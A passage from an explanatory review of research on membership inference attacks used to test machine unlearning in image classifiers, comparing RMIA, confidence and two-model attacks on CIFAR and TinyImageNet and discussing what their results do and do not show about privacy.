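| Confidence | 66.17% | 0.36% | 81.90% | 8.68% |

(Another table in the paper gives LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 56.19%.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that RMIA is much better than other attacks when false alarms have to be rare. Their results support this only in some settings. RMIA narrowly leads on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it detects nothing at the same low false-alarm rate. They trained only five reference models for attacks that needed them, while the AMUN experiments used 128, and this may have weakened RMIA. Since the confidence attack takes little computation, an operator should run it alongside RMIA and act on the worse result.

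Results for individual images are even less reliable. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues applied RMIA to the same forget set, a random tenth of CIFAR-100, in the original and retrained models. It correctly labelled 79.7% of the images as training data for the original model. For the retrained model, which was not trained on any of them, it correctly labelled 75.9% as unseen and wrongly labelled the rest, about a quarter, as training data. If an attack flags one person's image after unlearning, the operator needs to know how often it also flags that image in models retrained without it.

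Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks with similar overall success often succeed on entirely different subsets of the data, so they can expose different people. If two attacks each expose 2% of the forget set, with no images in common, 4% of the images are at risk, but a test using only one of the attacks would find 2%.

### Attackers who have seen both models

All these tests assume that the attacker sees only the unlearned model. Someone who used the service before the deletion may also have the original model's outputs. If the confidence for an image drops from 99% to 60% between versions, they can infer that the image was probably deleted, even if 60% is normal for an unseen image.

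Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that uses both models' probabilities for the correct class to sort images into forgotten, retained and unseen. When the operator had retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the attack was right 80.0% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 92.5% on TinyImageNet, compared with a third for random guessing. Matching a retrained model therefore does not hide which images an operator deleted.

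A lower score on this attack does not necessarily mean better unlearning, because a method that changed nothing would leave forgotten and retained images indistinguishable. On CIFAR-100, the attack's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for forgotten images was 79.7% after retraining but 67.8% after gradient ascent. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate methods leave some forgotten images looking like retained ones.

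They also report that unlearning puts the retained data at greater risk. On CIFAR-10, a standard attack recognised 80.27% of retained images as training data before retraining and 90.87% afterwards, or 92.87% according to another table in the paper. These figures cover only retained images, so the increase could also come from the attack labelling more images of every kind as training data.
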